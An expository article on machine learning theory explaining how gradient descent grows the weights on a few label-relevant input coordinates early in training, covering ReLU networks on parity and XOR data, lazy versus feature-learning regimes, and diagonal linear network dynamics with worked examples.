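# How gradient descent amplifies a few signal coordinates early in neural network training

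## What is being amplified, and what does a proof about it track?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. The weights start as small random numbers. In many problems only a few components of the input are relevant to the label, and random weights give those components little influence on the output. Mathematical papers, most of them from the 2020s, track individual weights through early training. They prove, for simplified networks and artificial data, that the weights on the few useful components grow until they dominate, while the others stay small or shrink. *Random Feature Amplification* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2023) gave the process its name. Amplification means that the useful part of the weights gains a larger share of the total, either because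 it grows or because the rest shrinks.

### The network and its update

Most of the proofs concern a two-layer network. Given an input x, a list of d numbers, it computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₚσ(wₚ·x)

and predicts the label +1 or −1 according to the sign of f(x). Each term of the sum is a neuron. A neuron has a weight vector w, with one entry for every entry of the input, and a single output weight a. The function σ is usually the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so a neuron is active only on inputs for which w·x is positive.

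The loss measures how badly the output fits the label y. A common choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). It equals 0.69 when the output is zero, about 0.05 when the output is 3 with the right sign, and about 3.05 when it is 3 with the wrong sign. The gradient is the list of slopes of the average loss, one slope for each weight. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of it, the learning rate η, from the weights, and repeats. For a ReLU neuron the chain rule turns this step into

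w ← w + η a · average of [ y g(x) x, counted only where w·x > 0 ]

where g(x) = 1/(1 + exp(y f(x))) lies between 0 and 1 and stays close to ½ as long as the network's output is close to zero. So each step adds inputs to the weight vector, with a sign that depends on the label, and only those inputs on which the neuron is already active. If a direction has nothing to do with the label, its contributions mostly cancel. If it is related to the label among the active inputs, they pile up.

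The population gradient averages over the whole distribution from which the data come. Nobody can compute it from finite data, but it has clean formulas, and the proofs use it. In practice, each step averages over a batch of examples instead, which is called minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD). *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) gives its update rule in the same form. A batch of m examples typically estimates each component of the population gradient with an error of order 1/√m. If the useful component has size 0.01, it takes about 10,000 examples to bring the error down to the same size.

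### Three artificial data sets

In a sparse parity task, the input is a random vector of plus and minus ones, and the label is the product of k hidden entries. For example, if the input is (+1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1) and the hidden entries are the first, second and fifth, the label is (+1)(−1)(−1) = +1. The signal coordinates of a neuron are then the first, second and fifth entries of its weight vector, and the other three are noise coordinates. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) use this task in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* because knowing only some of the hidden entries does not help predict the label. The product of the first and second entries alone, or of any other wrong set of entries, has exactly zero correlation with the label.

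Frei and colleagues instead use four clusters centred at ±μ₁ and ±μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular. Points near ±μ₁ have the label +1, and points near ±μ₂ have the label −1. In the plane, this puts the positive points around (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the negative ones around (0, 1) and (0, −1), which is the pattern of the logical function XOR. A straight line through the origin separates the classes no better than chance, and a line placed elsewhere can get at most three of the four clusters right, but four ReLU neurons pointing at the four centres can separate the classes. Parity with k = 2 has the same geometry. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, rewrites it as four clusters at the corners of a square in the two signal coordinates, with random signs in the other d − 2 coordinates.

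The two versions of XOR are not equally hard. In Glasgow's version, every irrelevant coordinate varies as much as the two relevant ones, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls like 1/d. Frei and colleagues assume tight clusters, for which the ratio does not fall with d. We can therefore infer little about parity from a sample count proved for tight clusters.

*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses a data model motivated by images, where only some patches relate to what the picture shows. Each input has two patches, in either order: the signal vector μ multiplied by the label, and random noise perpendicular to μ. For example, with μ = (2, 0, 0) and the label −1, the patches might be (−2, 0, 0) and (0, 0.7, −1.2). The network applies the same weight vectors to both patches. Training uses the same n examples at every step, so when d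 is larger than n, the network can also fit the labels using the noise patches alone. A network that does this will guess at random on new data. The relevant noise components in this model are therefore the projections of w onto the noise patches in the training set.

### Starting from 0.01

The alignment of a weight vector with a signal direction is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a random vector in high dimension, it is close to zero. In the construction from the University of Washington's *521 lecture 7*, u is a fixed unit vector and each entry of v is randomly +1/√d or −1/√d, so v has length 1. The alignment is the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ. Each product is as likely to be positive as negative, so the mean is zero. The variance is (u₁² + … + u_d²)/d, which is 1/d because u has length 1. The typical size of the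 alignment is the square root of the variance, 1/√d, or 0.01 when d = 10,000.

Widening the network does little to improve the best alignment at initialization. Among 10,000 random neurons in 10,000 dimensions, the best-aligned one has an alignment of about 0.04. The probability that a given neuron starts with an alignment of at least 0.5 is below one in 10⁶⁰⁰. Training must therefore produce nearly all of the alignment in a trained network.

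Let s be the length of the signal part of a weight vector and r the length of everything else, so that the alignment is s/√(s² + r²). Raising the alignment from 0.01 to 0.9 requires s/r to grow by a factor of about 200. The small initial alignment matters because the early updates build on it. For XOR data, the average of yx over all inputs is zero, so a neuron active on every input would get no net update in the early phase, when the output is still near zero. But a ReLU neuron is active on only about half the inputs. If it tilts slightly towards one cluster, that half includes slightly more of the cluster, so the average no longer cancels and the next update can add to the signal part.

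### Why weights that barely move cannot do it

The theory of network training that matured first describes a situation in which none of this happens. If the weights θ move only a little from their initial values θ₀, the network is close to its linear approximation:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀)

The vector ∇f(x; θ₀) is a list of features of the input. The random initial weights fix these features, and training only changes how the network combines them. The network is therefore equivalent to a kernel method, a classical technique that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. This is why the setting is called the kernel regime, also known as the lazy or neural tangent kernel regime.

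Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced lazy training, in which the weights hardly move, to the scale of the model's output. If that output is multiplied by a large factor α, a weight change of order 1/α is enough to fit the labels. They also generated labels with a network of three neurons and trained a larger ReLU network to reproduce them. The larger network's neurons turned towards the directions of those three when its initial weights were small. When its initial weights were large, it fitted the training data just as well while its weights hardly moved, but in 100 dimensions its error on new data grew with the initialisation scale, the typical size of the weights before training.

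A proof confined to the kernel regime cannot show amplification. If a weight vector moves by 1% of its length, its alignment with any direction changes by at most about 0.01, so a neuron that starts with an alignment of 0.01 ends with at most about 0.02. Reaching 0.9 requires a displacement comparable to the vector's length, and the linear approximation is not guaranteed to hold at that distance.

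In feature learning, the hidden weights move that far and come to represent directions that the initial weights did not. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that, for a broad family of ways to scale the weights and learning rate, an infinitely wide network either learns features or follows the kernel description, but not both. Their theorem assumes that the training time stays fixed as the width grows. At finite width the transition between the two is gradual, and Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, describes it as controlled by a single parameter. For a very wide network to reach the feature-learning end, its initial outputs must be small, which is one reason the amplification proofs start from small weights.

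Papers disagree about whether networks in the kernel regime can learn features. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that features can be meaningfully defined there, and can evolve, if the neurons are considered in aggregate. That seems a fair objection to the claim that these networks learn no features, but it does not show that amplification occurs in them. Amplification is a claim about single weight vectors, and the same paper grants that those converge to their initial values as width increases. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) takes the stricter view that a fixed kernel cannot capture feature learning.

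XOR is still learnable in the kernel regime, but a kernel method needs on the order of d² examples, while the feature-learning network that Glasgow analysed needs roughly d, up to logarithmic factors. At d = 10,000, the kernel method needs on the order of a hundred million examples, and the network needs some multiple of ten thousand.

### The common shape of the proofs

A proof of amplification begins by splitting each weight vector into components. Glasgow splits it into the part along the cluster direction that matches the sign of the neuron's output weight, the part along the opposing cluster direction, and the part perpendicular to both. Cao and colleagues write it as its initial value, plus a multiple of μ, plus a multiple of each training example's noise patch. Both decompositions let the proof track a few coefficients per neuron instead of thousands of interacting weights.

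Neurons interact only through the network's output, which enters the update via g(x). In the early phase g(x) is nearly constant, so each neuron evolves almost as if the others were absent. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) add in *Alternating Gradient Flows* that, in networks started from very small weights, a neuron near zero changes direction much faster than it changes length, so it can align with a signal well before it affects the output.

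With the neurons separated, the population gradient gives one recursion for each piece. In the simplest case they look like this:

s ← (1 + ηc)s + error  and  r ← r + error

where c is a positive constant that depends on the task. Take ηc = 0.1, ignore the errors, and start from s = 0.01 and r = 1. After 24 steps the alignment is still just under 0.1. After 56 it is 0.9. Making the dimension a hundred times larger cuts the starting alignment to 0.001 and adds only about 24 steps. Not every task is this generous, and for some of them the signal grows far more slowly at first.

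Most of the work in the proof is bounding the errors that arise because a batch differs from the population and the true loss differs from the simplified one with constant g(x). In the example, the first step adds 0.001 to the signal, so an error of that size in the wrong direction would cancel it. Glasgow's bound on the error in the whole gradient can't rule this out, because near initialisation it is far larger than the signal's own gradient. The proof works only because a separate argument shows that the error in the two signal coordinates is much smaller.

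Recent papers still use the same plan. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) simplifies the loss around zero output, compares how a genuine signal and a misleading shortcut grow, and bounds the gap between the simplified and true gradients. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) extends the idea to deeper networks trained one layer at a time. Its update for a neuron contains a constant term and a term proportional to the current weights. The proportional term amplifies some directions more than others.

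The recursions are accurate only while the network's output is small and the noise components are under control, but the evidence that the noise components stay under control comes from the recursions themselves. Proofs avoid this circularity with an inductive hypothesis, a list of conditions on the network's state. It might require that on a certain group of neurons the signal exceeds the remainder by some factor, and that no neuron's weight vector has grown too long. The proof shows that the conditions hold at the start and that, if they hold at one step, they also hold at the next, perhaps with slightly worse constants. Each step therefore relies only on conditions already established for the step before it.

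Because of this slight worsening, these arguments have a stopping time, a step count up to which the accumulated errors stay small enough for the proof to work. Once the signal dominates, Glasgow's argument switches to a different approximation and continues with a hypothesis that the network stays "signal-heavy". Frei and colleagues show that two conditions hold after the first step for each neuron in a large group. The neuron is active on every training example in its own cluster and on none in the opposite one, and it has only a small component along the other class's direction. They maintain these conditions until the number of steps reaches one quarter of the inverse learning rate, when they stop training.

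## What is the simplest model in which a few coordinates outgrow the rest?

Proofs about ReLU networks need inductive hypotheses and stopping times because nobody can solve the training equations exactly. A diagonal linear network is simple enough to solve with ordinary calculus, and a few of its coordinates still outgrow the rest. It has one neuron per input. Neuron i multiplies its input xᵢ by a weight vᵢ and then by an output weight uᵢ, with no activation function in between, so the network computes

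f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ + … + u_d v_d x_d

The product wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ is the effective weight of input i. The model is linear in x, as in linear regression, but training adjusts uᵢ and vᵢ instead of their product, which changes how the weights grow.

### Deriving the growth of one weight

Suppose the label is y = β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d, and the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one. The squared loss, half the average of (y − f(x))², is then a sum of terms ½(βᵢ − wᵢ)², one per coordinate. We can therefore follow one coordinate at a time and drop the index.

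Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so t = 7 corresponds to 700 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The two factors obey

du/dt = v(β − w)  and  dv/dt = u(β − w)

and the product rule gives dw/dt = (u² + v²)(β − w). If u and v start equal, they stay equal, because their equations are then identical. In that case u² + v² = 2w, and

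dw/dt = 2w(β − w)

This is the logistic equation, familiar from models of population growth. The easiest way to solve it is to look at the ratio w/(β − w), which compares what the weight has learned with what it still has to learn. Differentiating shows that this ratio grows at the exponential rate 2β from start to finish. Solving for w gives

w(t) = β / (1 + (β/w₀ − 1)e^(−2βt))

where w₀ is the initial value. While w is small, it is close to w₀e^(2βt). The growth then slows as w approaches β, which produces an S-shaped curve. The weight reaches half its target at t = ln(β/w₀ − 1)/(2β), so a smaller start means a longer wait. The climb from 10% to 90% of the target takes about 2.2/β however small the start was.

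In the early phase, each step of size η multiplies u by about 1 + ηβ, which is the signal recursion of the previous section with c = β. A noise coordinate has β = 0, so its equation is dw/dt = −2w². If w starts at 0.000001, it takes 500,000 units of time to halve. The ratio of signal to noise in this model therefore rises almost entirely because the signal grows.

In ordinary linear regression, which trains w directly, the equation is dw/dt = β − w. Weights that start at zero therefore all cover the same fraction of the distance to their targets in the same time. With targets 1 and 0.5, the second weight is always half the first. In the diagonal network, the extra factor 2w makes growth proportional to current size, so a small difference in rate compounds.

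### Targets of 1 and 0.5

If both weights start at 0.000001, the first reaches 0.5 at t = 6.9, when the second is only about 0.001. The second reaches half of its target at t = 13.1, long after the first has settled at 1. The loss starts at 0.625, drops to about 0.125 as the first weight rises, stays close to that level for a while, and then falls to zero.

If both weights start at 0.09 instead, the second is already at 0.21 when the first reaches 0.5, and the first is only at 0.67 when the second reaches half its target. Their rises overlap, so the loss has no plateau between them.

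The growth rates are the same in both runs, but the weights separate less in the second run because they start larger and have less far to grow. Starting from 0.000001, the first weight grows by a factor of 500,000 to reach 0.5. In the same time, the second weight, growing at half the rate, increases by a factor of about 1,000. Starting from 0.09, the factors are only 5.6 and 2.3.

The closer the targets are, the smaller the initial weights must be. If the targets are 1 and 0.9 and both weights start at 0.000001, the second weight is near 0.2 when the first reaches 0.5. Keeping the second to 0.001 at that point would take an initial value of about 10⁻³⁰. *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows* (Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien, 2026) describes the limit in which the initial value ε goes to zero and each logistic curve becomes a step, if time is measured in units of log(1/ε). In the earlier example,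 the steps come at 0.5 and 1 in those units. The paper's simulations of the approach to this limit start from 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

### What correlated inputs change

With correlated inputs the coordinates no longer evolve separately. For equal starts, the equation becomes

dwᵢ/dt = 2wᵢgᵢ

where gᵢ is the average of xᵢ times the residual, the part of the label that the network's output does not yet account for. Keep the targets 1 and 0.5, but let the two inputs have a correlation of 0.5. At the start, g is 1.25 for the first input and 1 for the second. The first weight wins and rises to 1.25, overshooting its target because it also covers part of the second input's contribution. This leaves a residual whose correlation with the second input is only 0.375. The second weight keeps growing, more slowly than before, and as it becomes large the first falls back to 1.

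A noise coordinate can even grow first. Suppose the label is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated, and a third input, x₃, has no effect on the label but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. Then x₃ has a correlation of 1.2 with the label, while x₁ and x₂ each have a correlation of 1. From a small start, the weight on x₃ rises to about 1.2 before the other two weights become visible, and returns towards zero once they do. The early phase amplifies correlation with the label, so the inputs must not be too strongly correlated with each other if it is to pick out the coordinates on which the label depends.

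The plateaus in these runs lie near saddle points, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The origin is a saddle point because the loss for a single coordinate near it is about ½β² − βuv. For positive β, this loss falls if u and v grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) proves that every point with zero gradient is either a global minimum or a saddle, and that at each saddle the nonzero effective weights minimise the loss with the others held at zero. In the uncorrelated example, the saddles are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Training from a small equal start passes close to the first two but not the third.

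Pesme and Flammarion's main theorem covers correlated inputs. As the initial scale goes to zero and time is rescaled to match, the effective weights jump from saddle to saddle, and an explicit algorithm computes every saddle and jump time. The algorithm keeps a running total of each coordinate's gradient, and an inactive coordinate switches on when its total reaches a threshold. The total includes gradient accumulated while other coordinates were being learned, so the coordinate with the largest current gradient may not be the next to switch on. They point out that this contradicts the common belief that training leaves each saddle along the direction in which the loss curves down most steeply.

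If the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the targets well separated, the jumps come in decreasing order of |βᵢ|, at rescaled times close to 1/|βᵢ|. Otherwise coordinates can switch off as well as on. In one of their examples, the true weights are −0.2 and 2. The first weight initially rises to +0.2, which has the wrong sign. Then the second jumps to 1.6 and the first returns to zero. The weights reach −0.2 and 2 only after a further wait.

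### Why the sign has to wait

To go from +0.2 to −0.2, the first weight in that example must shrink to its initial size and then grow slowly again. The squares u² and v² have the same derivative, 2w times a gradient term, so their difference never changes, as Kunin and colleagues note in their account of the same model. Pesme and Flammarion start each coordinate at u = √2α and v = 0, where α is the initial scale, which allows the product to grow with either sign and keeps u² − v² at 2α². For the product to change sign, v must pass through zero, and at that moment both u and v are back at their initial values.

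*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) extends the analysis to networks with three or more factors per coordinate and to more general starting directions. In this analysis, training alternates between two phases, selection and learning. During selection, the inactive weights are all tiny and the residual hardly changes. Each inactive coordinate has to cover a distance that depends on its starting point and the form of the network, and it moves at a speed equal to its correlation with the residual. The coordinate with the smallest ratio of distance to speed becomes active. During learning, the active weights together minimise the loss.

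Learning time does not depend on the initial scale s, but selection takes a time of order log(1/s) with two factors and 1/s with three. At s = 0.001 these are about 7 and 1,000, ignoring constants. As s shrinks, selection takes up nearly all of training. Changing the sign of an active weight would take another period as long as selection, so its sign is effectively fixed during the learning phase. Each learning phase therefore amounts to minimising the loss over the active weights with their signs fixed, and a weight stops at zero if reducing the loss further would require it to change sign.

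The starting point can also affect which coordinates grow first. With two factors, doubling a small initial weight saves a fixed amount of time, which becomes negligible relative to the total wait as s goes to zero. With three factors, growth is faster than exponential and doubling all three initial values roughly halves the wait, so a coordinate that starts larger can outgrow one with a stronger correlation.

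This carries over to the final solution when there are fewer examples than inputs and many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Pesme and Flammarion's network ends at the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have few nonzero entries. Zhao and colleagues show that their broader class of networks minimises a weighted version of that sum. In their example with four inputs and two training examples, the ordinary sum selects the third and fourth inputs. Halving the first input's coefficient in the sum selects the first and fourth instead, and this solution is also sparse and fits the data.

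The locking is exact only in the limit. To test the theory, Zhao and colleagues trained from initial weights at a scale of 10⁻⁶⁰, using high-precision arithmetic and a learning rate of 0.1. The weights after each learning phase closely matched the predictions, but one weight changed sign without first shrinking to its initial scale, because finite steps do not exactly preserve the conserved quantity. They acknowledge that such small initial weights are impractical. I think the result is a good guide to the order of events, but a weaker guide to how long a practical network would take.

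### Inputs with unequal variances

Even when inputs are uncorrelated, unequal variances affect which coordinates grow fastest. If input i has variance σᵢ², its coordinate's early growth rate in the diagonal network is 2σᵢ²βᵢ. A coordinate with input variance 4 and target 0.5 therefore grows twice as fast as one with input variance 1 and target 1.

Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, studied this effect in a fully connected two-layer linear network. Their inputs have the same variance in all directions except one, where it is larger. Weights that start small first grow along the correlation between inputs and label, which is tilted from the target direction towards the high-variance one. Once that growth saturates, the weights turn towards the target.

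In one of their simulations, the high-variance direction has 21 times the variance of the others and an alignment of 0.3 with the target. The early growth direction has an alignment of 0.99 with the high-variance direction and 0.44 with the target, so the first sharp drop in the loss comes from weights that are poorly aligned with the target. The length of this early phase grows with log(1/s), as in the diagonal network. The weights then turn toward the target without another long wait near a saddle, in a time set mainly by the input variance along the remaining direction. They don't need to turn if the high-variance direction is parallel or perpendicular to the target, because the correlation then points the same way as the target.

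Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) found in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* that the features after one gradient step can improve prediction when the inputs vary strongly along a direction aligned with the target. They also proved that when the inputs vary equally in every direction, those features cannot beat a well-tuned regression on the original features.

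### From coordinates to singular directions

The logistic equation entered this field through fully connected linear networks. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) wanted to explain why training often shows long plateaus followed by rapid improvement. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of modes, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called its singular value. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the initial weights are already aligned with the modes of the input-output correlation matrix, each mode follows the logistic equation with its singular value in place of β, so the network learns stronger modes first. The formula was also a reasonable approximation for linear networks started from small random weights and for a tanh network trained on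 the same task, though they warned that the match with the tanh network probably depends on the problem.

A randomly initialized network has to align with the target's singular directions before it can amplify them. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, October 2026) shows that this alignment happens while the loss is still flat, in a time that does not grow as the initial scale ρ shrinks. The network's singular values grow later, and by time s·log(1/ρ) it has learned the target's singular values above 1/(2s), provided it has enough hidden neurons. For singular values of 1 and 0.5, this gives the same jump times as the two-target example. When the number of modes grows in proportion to the dimension, the steps in the loss merge into a smooth curve, so a smooth loss curve does not rule out learning one mode after another.

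Random batches do not seem to change the order in which a network learns singular values. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, trained a six-layer linear network on a target with five singular values. With SGD, the network still learned them from largest to smallest, but took longer to learn each one.

Results for coordinates do not always carry over to singular directions. Kunin and colleagues have a proof for diagonal networks, but they only conjecture, with support from simulations, that fully connected linear networks learn one mode at a time when inputs are correlated. Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien analysed a related matrix model in which the solution keeps moving between jumps instead of resting at a saddle. They caution against extrapolating from diagonal networks to matrix factorisation or other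 architectures.

### Interactions between inputs

The most serious omission is the activation function. A linear network can only use each input's separate contribution, so it cannot find interactions. In the XOR task, neither input alone correlates with the label x₁x₂, so every coordinate behaves like a noise coordinate and none grows. Adding the product x₁x₂ as an extra input would solve this, because its weight would grow at rate 2. But with 10,000 inputs, there are about 50 million pairwise products to add. A ReLU network doesn't need these extra inputs, because each neuron responds to only part of the data.

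Nonlinear networks do not always learn modes one at a time either. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) finds that, when the target has several modes, the network leaves its first saddle along a single direction that combines them, so their linear parts grow together. The paper leaves open how the network learns the nonlinear remainder. In contrast, Kunin and colleagues trained a two-layer network with a squared activation on modular addition, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. They encoded the numbers with a pattern made of three waves of strength 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the waves in that order, with a separate group of neurons for each.

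## How much can a single gradient step reveal?

A ReLU neuron responds to only part of the data, so its first gradient can already single out the components that the label depends on, even for XOR. But the useful part of the gradient can be very small, and measuring it can take very many examples.

### Parity and the majority function

Barak and colleagues begin with one ReLU neuron whose d weights all equal 1, with d odd. The neuron is active when more than half of the input entries are +1. They use the loss −y f(x), whose gradient is about twice that of the logistic loss when the output is near zero. A gradient step changes weight i in proportion to the average of yxᵢ, counting inputs that leave the neuron inactive as zero.

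The label y is the product of the k hidden entries. If entry i is one of them, yxᵢ is the product of the other k − 1 hidden entries, because xᵢ² = 1. If entry i is irrelevant, yxᵢ is a product of k + 1 entries. The gradient is therefore larger on the hidden entries if having mostly positive entries correlates more strongly with a product of k − 1 entries than with a product of k + 1.

For d = 5 and k = 2, the gradient can be computed by hand. Let the first two entries be the hidden ones. Of the 32 possible inputs, 16 have a positive majority. For the first weight, yx₁ equals x₂, which is +1 on 11 of those 16 and −1 on 5. Counting the other 16 as zero, the average over all 32 inputs is 6/32, or 0.1875. For the third weight, yx₃ equals x₁x₂x₃, which is +1 on 7 of the 16 and −1 on 9, so the average is −2/32, or −0.0625. The gradient is therefore three times as large in magnitude for the hidden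 entries as for the others. With d = 101, the two magnitudes are about 0.040 and 0.0004, a factor of 99. In general the factor is (d − k)/(k − 1), so adding irrelevant entries increases the contrast, even though both magnitudes shrink.

These averages are Fourier coefficients. Any function of ±1 entries can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of entries. The weight on each product is its Fourier coefficient, which equals the average of the function times that product. The order of a coefficient is the number of entries in its product. The neuron's on-off pattern is ½ + ½Maj(x), where the majority function Maj is the sign (+1 or −1) of the sum of the entries. So the gradient on a hidden entry is half of a majority coefficient of order k − 1, and the gradient on any other entry is half of one of order k + 1. Barak and colleagues say that a function has a Fourier gap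 of γ at the hidden set if every coefficient for the set with one entry removed is larger in absolute value, by at least γ, than every coefficient for the set with one irrelevant entry added.

The calculation works only for even k. Reversing the sign of every entry reverses the majority but leaves a product of an even number of entries unchanged, so majority has no coefficients of even order. If k is 3, the gradient depends only on coefficients of orders 2 and 4, so it is zero in every coordinate. Networks in the same paper's experiments did learn parities with k = 3, so the calculation for this neuron cannot fully explain what happens in practice.

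### How many examples the gap requires

The squares of majority's coefficients add up to 1. Majority is symmetric in its entries, so all coefficients of the same order are equal. The number of sets of k − 1 entries grows like d^(k−1), so each coefficient of order k − 1 is at most about d^(−(k−1)/2). A classical formula shows that the coefficients reach this size when k − 1 is odd. Those of order k + 1 are smaller by a factor of about d, so the gap between the two orders is also about d^(−(k−1)/2).

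If the error in every component of the measured gradient is below half the gap, the k largest components in absolute value are exactly those of the hidden entries. The sampling error is of order 1/√n, so reducing it to the size of the gap takes n of order d^(k−1) samples, with an extra logarithmic factor to get all d components right at once.

For d = 101 and k = 2, half the gap is about 0.02. With 20,000 examples, the standard error of each component is 0.005, and the two hidden entries stand out with a probability of about 99%. For k = 4, the gap is roughly a hundred times smaller, and reaching the same probability takes about 200 million examples. The gradient step needs this many because it learns from averages over the examples. An algorithm that solves equations for the hidden entries needs far fewer when the labels have no noise.

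### From finding the entries to training a network

Identifying the hidden entries is easier than giving a neuron good weights. In the case with 20,000 examples, the signal part of the measured gradient has length 0.056. The errors in the 99 irrelevant components are only 0.005 each, but together they have length 0.05. A neuron that took this gradient as its weight vector would have an alignment of about 0.75 with the signal. The alignment would be 0.997 with the exact population gradient and 0.14 with the all-ones vector.

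Barak and colleagues' training theorem requires a batch of order d^k, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of d^(k−1), because errors on d irrelevant weights add up to √d times a single error. Each error therefore has to be smaller by a factor of √d, which takes d times as many examples. With batches this large, they prove that SGD with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), trains a two-layer ReLU network to any desired accuracy on parities with even k and odd d. The number of steps is polynomial in the dimension, the width and the inverse of the target error.

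The network has an unusual initialisation, in which each entry of each weight vector is +1 or −1 at random. Neurons come in pairs with identical weight vectors and biases but opposite output weights, so the network's initial output is zero. The biases, constants added before the ReLU, are smaller than 1 in size. The sum of an odd number of ±1 entries is always at least 1 in size, so such a bias cannot change which inputs activate a neuron. The majority calculation therefore still applies, with signs that depend on the neuron's weights.

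In the first step, weight decay is strong enough to shrink the initial weights to zero, leaving only the gradient multiplied by the learning rate. After that, SGD trains only the output weights. In about a 2^(−k) fraction of the neurons, the initial signs on the k hidden entries all agree with the output weight in the way the proof requires, and the weights on those entries all come out near 1/(2k). The output of such a neuron depends on how many hidden entries are +1. The label flips each time that number goes up by one, and k of these neurons with different biases are enough to reproduce this pattern. To contain them, the network needs a width of order k·2^k, up to a logarithmic factor.

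That width does not depend on d. By contrast, Barak and colleagues show that a linear model with bounded weights on fixed features needs a number of features that grows like d^k to fit every possible parity, so the gradient step has learned features. But the theorem does not fully describe ordinary training, since their networks also learned from Gaussian initial weights and with batches as small as one example. Extending the proof to other initial weights would require lower bounds on the Fourier coefficients of functions other than majority, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

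### Random feature amplification on four clusters

Frei and colleagues obtain a one-step result from Gaussian initial weights, using a number of examples that hardly depends on d. Their task is easier because the data form four tight clusters, at ±μ₁ and ±μ₂, but harder because an adversary can flip a small constant fraction of the labels. Training changes only the hidden weights. Half of the neurons have a positive output weight and half have a negative one.

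At initialisation, nearly every positive neuron is slightly aligned with +μ₁ or −μ₁, with an alignment of order 1/√d, and nearly every negative neuron is slightly aligned with +μ₂ or −μ₂. The proof sorts the neurons into four groups according to which of these vectors they align with. With high probability, each group contains close to a quarter of the network, and the few neurons left over are almost exactly perpendicular to μ₁ if they are positive, or to μ₂ if they are negative.

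An alignment this small is too weak to make a neuron respond to a whole cluster, because the samples within a cluster vary by a comparable amount along the neuron's weight vector. For example, with d = 10,000 and Gaussian clusters with a standard deviation of 0.005 in each direction, a positive neuron with an alignment of 0.002 with μ₁ is active on about 66% of the samples near +μ₁ and 34% of those near −μ₁. Active samples near +μ₁ push the weights towards μ₁, and those near −μ₁ push them away, so the difference of 32 percentage points determines the net push. Since the alignment and the spread both scale like 1/√d, this difference does not shrink as the dimension grows, which lets the proof turn an alignment of order 1/√d into a push of constant size.

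Flipped labels reduce the surplus. In the worst case, the adversary flips the labels of exactly the samples that contribute to it, so the theorem holds only if the noise rate is below a fixed constant.

The first step has to outweigh the initial weights. Frei and colleagues start the weights very small and use a comparatively large learning rate, so that after one step the neuron points almost entirely where the gradient points. Barak and colleagues achieved the same effect with weight decay. In Frei and colleagues' proof, after the first step, every neuron in the four groups is aligned with its own cluster centre by more than a constant.

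The first step aligns the neuron with the plane in which the label varies, but not with the right direction within it, so the neuron is not yet a good feature. For example, a positive neuron that initially leans equally towards μ₁ and μ₂ gets a push along μ₁ and an equally strong push away from μ₂, because the samples near μ₂ have the label −1. Its alignment becomes 0.71 with μ₁ and −0.71 with μ₂.

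The rest of the proof shows that the two conditions introduced earlier, which the paper calls neuron alignment and almost-orthogonality, continue to hold. Neuron alignment means that a neuron is active on all of its own cluster and none of the opposite one. It holds after the first step because the neuron's cosine with its cluster centre is now much larger than the spread within a cluster. Almost-orthogonality means that the neuron's component along the other class's direction stays below about three times the most that a single step could add to it.

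Frei and colleagues use an example to show that neuron alignment is not enough. Suppose half of the positive neurons point along μ₁ + 100μ₂ and half along −μ₁ − 100μ₂, while the negative neurons point along ±μ₂. Every neuron responds to its own cluster and not to the opposite one, but the network computes something proportional to |(μ₁ + 100μ₂)·x| − |μ₂·x|. This expression equals 99 at x = ±μ₂, where the label is −1, so the network misclassifies both negative clusters.

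The update rule counteracts this outcome. If a positive neuron leans towards −μ₂, the samples there activate it, and because their labels are negative, the update pushes it back. Its component along μ₂ therefore stays small, while its component along its own cluster centre grows by at least a fixed amount at every step. This growth is linear, rather than exponential as in a diagonal network, because the set of samples in its own cluster that activate the neuron no longer changes. After enough steps, the own-cluster component dominates, and the network behaves like |μ₁·x| − |μ₂·x|, which classifies all four clusters correctly.

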